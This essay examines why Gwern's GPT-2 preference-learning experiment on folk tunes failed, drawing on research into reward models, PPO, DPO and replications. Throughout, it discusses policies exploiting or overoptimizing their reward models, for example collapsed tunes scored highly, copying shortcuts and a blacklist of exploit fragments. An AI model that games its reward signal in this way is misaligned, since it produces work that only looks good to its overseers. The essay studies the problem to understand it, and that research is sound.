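The last possible cause is that the automatic ratings outweighed Gwern's own. They made up about 71 per cent of the total and could teach the reward model only to recognise notation that would not play. A reward model that learned this could predict most of its training data well while learning very little about his taste. It seems plausible that this contributed, and it would have been easy to check by training one reward model on the hand ratings alone and comparing the two on ratings held out from both models' training.

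In 2020, nostalgebraist pointed out that preference learning joins two nearly separate parts, a reward model that learns from people and a reinforcement-learning stage that would work the same way with any other score. Gwern had complained mostly about the second part, which he found frustrating and unstable, and nostalgebraist noted that the reward model could still have been very successful. Gwern replied that he had blamed the reward model at the time, because it "just wasn't picking up on the subtle esthetics I wanted it to." He doubted that his labels were the problem, since nobody could rate his preferences better than he could.

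The collapsed tunes support Gwern to some extent, since a reward model that scores them highly is plainly wrong about them. But it could be wrong about strange tunes and still rank ordinary ones well. He could have tested the reward model separately from PPO by generating many tunes with the original GPT-2 and including the ones the reward model scored highest in a blind test. If he had preferred them, that would have shown that the reward model had learned something and PPO was failing to use it.

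His published rating script has a fault that he does not list among the causes. The script should record a tie when both tunes in a pair are broken, but that code never runs, because an earlier test awards the win to the second tune whenever the first is broken. The reward model therefore trained on some comparisons in which one unplayable tune was recorded as beating another. If the order within each pair was random, these false wins should roughly cancel out and add only noise, but it is unknown how many there were or whether they affected the result.

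## What can a home replication show, and what needs a lab?

Gwern ended with several plausible explanations for the failed music experiment and no way to choose between them. Labs have tested some of these explanations separately. Their results support his suspicion that he had too few ratings, and also suggest that he may have tested his final model at the wrong moment.

### Were 7,400 ratings too few?

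In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI ran their main experiments on a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about six times the size of the version Gwern used. After training on 5,000 human judgements, the model wrote cheerful continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time, and descriptive ones that they preferred 86 per cent of the time. Using 20,000 judgements made almost no difference. Language models can learn to recognise cheerfulness from very few examples, so the reward model probably had little left to learn.

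Summarising was harder. With 60,000 judgements, people preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to the original model's 96 per cent of the time, and to human-written ones just as often. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, and people preferred the first three sentences of the post to its summaries by 55 per cent to 45. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned this shortcut correctly, and more labels of the same kind would not have helped.

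A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to Gwern's. The researchers replaced the labellers with a sentiment classifier that always chose the text it scored highest, and trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 five times with different random seeds. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked nearly as well as training on the classifier's scores directly. Gwern's task was much harder, and he had far fewer ratings, which were less consistent than the classifier's.

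Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a similar substitute to measure exploitation itself. A fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then trained policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Having people score this many texts would have been very expensive.

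With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Beyond that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times gave no benefit, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Gwern worried that reward models only memorise their examples, as he suspected GAN discriminators do. The researchers measured accuracy on pairs they had held back from training, where a model that only memorised would have stayed at chance, so the improvement is evidence against that worry.

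Gwern's 7,429 ratings look safely above that threshold, but unlike the gold model's, some of his ratings surely contradicted his own standard. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, his account of the project, he describes playing about ten seconds of each tune, slightly sped up. He also arranged the pairs so that no comparison repeated another, which saved time but left him no way to measure his consistency.

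By a rough calculation, if a fraction *q* of choices between two tunes are wrong, each choice carries 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an error-free choice. His 7,429 ratings would then carry as much information as about 2,070 error-free ones at an error rate of 20 per cent, and about 490 at 35 per cent. Learning doesn't depend on information alone, but moderate inconsistency could have reduced his effective number of ratings to the level where Gao and colleagues' proxies had learned almost nothing.

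No published law yet predicts how many ratings he needed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect, and it describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

### When to stop training

Gao and colleagues did find a formula for how true quality changes as a policy trains. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original, the gold score under reinforcement learning is approximately

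R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each experiment, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The gold score rises, peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls. It returns to its starting value when *d* is e times its value at the peak, which corresponds to a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. The proxy's score can keep rising long after the peak, so someone watching only that score would see steady progress.

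Gwern's blind test used the model from the end of his last run, which he stopped at about 7,000 iterations, shortly before he expected it to diverge. If quality in music follows a similar curve, the best model came earlier, and the one he tested may already have been getting worse. He could have tested earlier saved copies too. At 20 seconds per tune, another 210 comparisons would have taken less than two and a half hours.

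He also used different sampling settings for the two models. For the original model, he sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability. For the trained model, he set the temperature to 0.95, which makes likely tokens slightly more likely. Some of the difference in quality, whichever model it favoured, may therefore have come from the sampling.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, since policies at the same distance from the original had the same gold score with or without it. They warn that this may depend on their settings, but it fits Gwern's experience. When he restored OpenAI's stronger penalty, the policy stayed stable for a long time and then collapsed abruptly, whereas earlier runs had deteriorated more gradually. Gwern used OpenAI's self-adjusting penalty, but most current implementations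 keep the penalty's strength fixed, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an overview of the field.

### Professionals had trouble with the code too

In 2023 Shengyi Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face rewrote OpenAI's program in PyTorch, a newer programming library, and matched the original's learning curves on the two style tasks almost exactly. They used similar datasets because some of OpenAI's files had been corrupted or lost.

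One detail they had to get right was in Adam, the standard procedure for updating a network's parameters. Adam divides each correction by a running estimate of its usual size, plus a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. PyTorch applies this constant at a different point in the calculation than TensorFlow, which OpenAI used, so the same setting produces larger early updates in PyTorch. After two rounds of updates, the policy had moved about six times as far from its starting point with PyTorch's version as with TensorFlow's, measured by approximate KL divergence. The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model drifted much further with PyTorch's, so someone testing only the small model could easily have missed the problem.

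They gave up on summarisation. A run took almost four days on a machine that cost $31.21 an hour, about $3,000 in total, and the training was brittle. The reward went up, but the model produced overfitted text and did not learn the selective copying that OpenAI had reported. Gwern's trouble with this code is therefore weak evidence about his competence or his graphics cards.

Huang and a different group, including others at Hugging Face, had more success in 2024 replicating OpenAI's later work on summarisation. They trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters with four random seeds each, on machines with eight H100 cards. The two larger sizes outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. The write-up lists more than 20 details of the method and includes the runs that failed.

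Several of those details concern how a text ends. The 2024 version puts a special token at the end of each text and takes the reward there, while the 2019 code takes it at the last position of a fixed-length block. When Gwern prepared his ratings, he padded short tunes with a long row of "<" characters. During PPO, the policy instead kept writing past the end of a short tune, so the reward model scored such tunes in a form it had rarely or never seen in training. Gwern does not mention this mismatch, and only a new run could show how much harm it did.

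### What became of his proposals

Gwern concluded that the method itself was wasteful, because a PPO run could take a day and expose only one kind of bad tune. He suggested several replacements.

Branwen wanted to fit explicit quality scores because he doubted that a reward model trained on pairs of texts learned a single scale of quality. He thought it might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But OpenAI's reward model reads one text at a time and gives it one number, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. The method already had the common scale he wanted, although the scores could still be wrong.

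He proposed adding a separate statistical step to estimate each tune's quality from all the comparisons, and then training the network to predict those estimates. This works best when tunes appear in several comparisons. In his data most tunes appeared in only one, so without further assumptions the estimates would do little more than separate winners from losers. His plan to choose new comparisons based on how uncertain the estimates were might have helped more, because he would have spent his listening time on the most informative comparisons.

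Gwern also wanted to improve tunes directly through the reward model, by holding its parameters constant and adjusting the input to raise the score, as researchers do with images. He hoped to improve many tunes at once and find many of the reward model's mistakes in a single run. He acknowledged that text consists of separate tokens and that the adjusted numbers may not correspond to any of them. He also expected the procedure to find exploits. It did not replace the usual approach, in which a policy writes texts and a reward model scores them.

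His wish to drop PPO came closest to later practice. The best-known alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It begins with a fact that Ziegler and colleagues had already used. For a given reward *r* and KL penalty β, the best possible policy is

π(*y*) = ρ(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z

where ρ is the original model and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*)/ρ(*y*)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels, and

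P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* = β log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − β log(π(B)/ρ(B))

DPO trains the policy to reduce −log P for the choices people made. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has multiplied the original model's odds of A against B by about 22,000. Then *m* is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 per cent. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy does not have to generate text during training.

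Gwern did not anticipate this derivation. His first plan kept the reward model and discarded the policy, the reverse of DPO. He later suggested, as an untested idea, writing the options into the training text as a ranked list, so that an ordinary language model would learn to produce the best one first. Like DPO, this would train one model on stored choices, but with a different training objective.

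DPO would have suited Branwen's computer because it needs less memory than PPO, which typically keeps three or four models loaded. DPO uses only the policy and the original model. The original never changes, so he could have computed its probabilities beforehand and kept only the policy in memory during training. DPO also needs comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and his ratings already have that form because all his tunes start from "X:".

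It would not necessarily have prevented exploitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also describes DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements are used in place of the gold score. Quality again rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the original.

### Preference training that worked on ABC notation

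*NotaGen* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined DPO with an automatic judge to write classical sheet music. The team trained a model of 516 million parameters on 1.6 million pieces in ABC notation, using eight H800 data-centre cards, and fine-tuned it on 8,948 classical works, each labelled with its period, composer and instruments. These labels are similar to the book numbers in Gwern's poetry.

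The researchers judged the generated pieces with CLaMP 2, a network that turns a piece of music into a list of numbers describing its general character. For each label, they averaged these numbers over the real works and scored each generated piece by its similarity to the average. They then used DPO to train the music generator on random pairs, each with a winner from the top 10 per cent and a loser from the bottom 10 per cent. They could then generate new pieces and repeat the process without human listeners.

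Plain DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between winner and loser, so it can make both less likely as long as the loser's likelihood falls further. Here the winners did become less likely and the music got worse, so the researchers added a penalty to prevent this. In listening tests that compared the models with human compositions, NotaGen did better than the earlier models.

This shows that preference training can work on music in ABC notation. It doesn't show which of Gwern's explanations was right, because nearly everything differed between the two projects. NotaGen trained on about 33 times as many pieces as Gwern's first folk model and had more than four times as many parameters. Its judge supplied as many judgments as the researchers wanted, always compared pieces with the same label, and paired very good examples with very bad ones. Its goal was also easier to define, because CLaMP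 2 rewards resemblance to existing works. Gwern wanted the tunes he personally would enjoy most, which no existing collection defines.

### Time, money and what one learns

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes a comparable project. Matthew Rahtz reproduced OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 work on preference learning, in which people compared short video clips of simulated tasks and simple games. He expected it to take three months of spare time, but it took eight. He spent about $850 on cloud computing. Getting even a supposedly simple task to work took four times as long as writing the first version of the code, and one mistake in scaling the data delayed him by a couple of months.

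Near the end, Gwern reran the settings that had worked on his simplest task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, and they succeeded in one run out of three. He never repeated a run with the same data and settings, so he could not tell whether a failure was due to the method or to chance. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI had a similar problem. They left error bars off a comparison of their models because they had no estimate of how much results varied between training runs, and repeating runs with human labellers was expensive.

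Rahtz thought the project made him a better engineer but hardly a better researcher, because the harder part of research is finding good questions. To improve at both, he suggested finding an interesting paper with clean code and trying to extend it. Gwern did roughly this, although the code was less clean than it looked.

His project is useful to others partly because he published so much of it. He documented that the program required fixed text lengths, had no obvious way to record a tie, and could leave failed processes occupying the cards' memory. The full-stop rule, which caused him the most trouble, was in OpenAI's paper, but he had overlooked how it would affect music. His blacklist contains more than a hundred fragments from collapsed tunes and records exploitation in more detail than an average score could. He also released all the ratings and the final model, so anyone can test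 his explanations or try DPO on the same data.

Better hardware would not have fixed some of the weaknesses. Gwern notes that the reward model usually trained in under an hour, so he could have tried a few hundred combinations of settings in three months. He could also have started with an artificial judge, as OpenAI did. For example, a short program could have scored tunes by the share of notes in the stated key, which would have given him unlimited consistent ratings. If PPO had then failed to raise that score, he would have known to look for a fault such as the full-stop rule before spending 40 hours listening.

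Faster cards also don't reduce the time people need to judge music. Gwern managed about 200 ratings an hour, so 60,000 would have taken him 300 hours, and a million would have taken 5,000. He thought the public might supply millions through a website, since his anime faces had drawn many visitors. Using public ratings could produce tunes with wide appeal, but it would no longer test whether a model could learn one person's taste.

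Some questions need larger models. Gwern suspected that his small reward model could not recognise exact repetition as a general fault. Finding out whether size was the obstacle would require training a larger one on the same ratings. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models gave better results, while policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters exploited the same reward model to almost the same extent. The 2024 study of DPO found that smaller models rely more heavily on simple features such as length. A home experiment may therefore exaggerate crude exploits, and it cannot show which subtler ones a much more capable policy would find.
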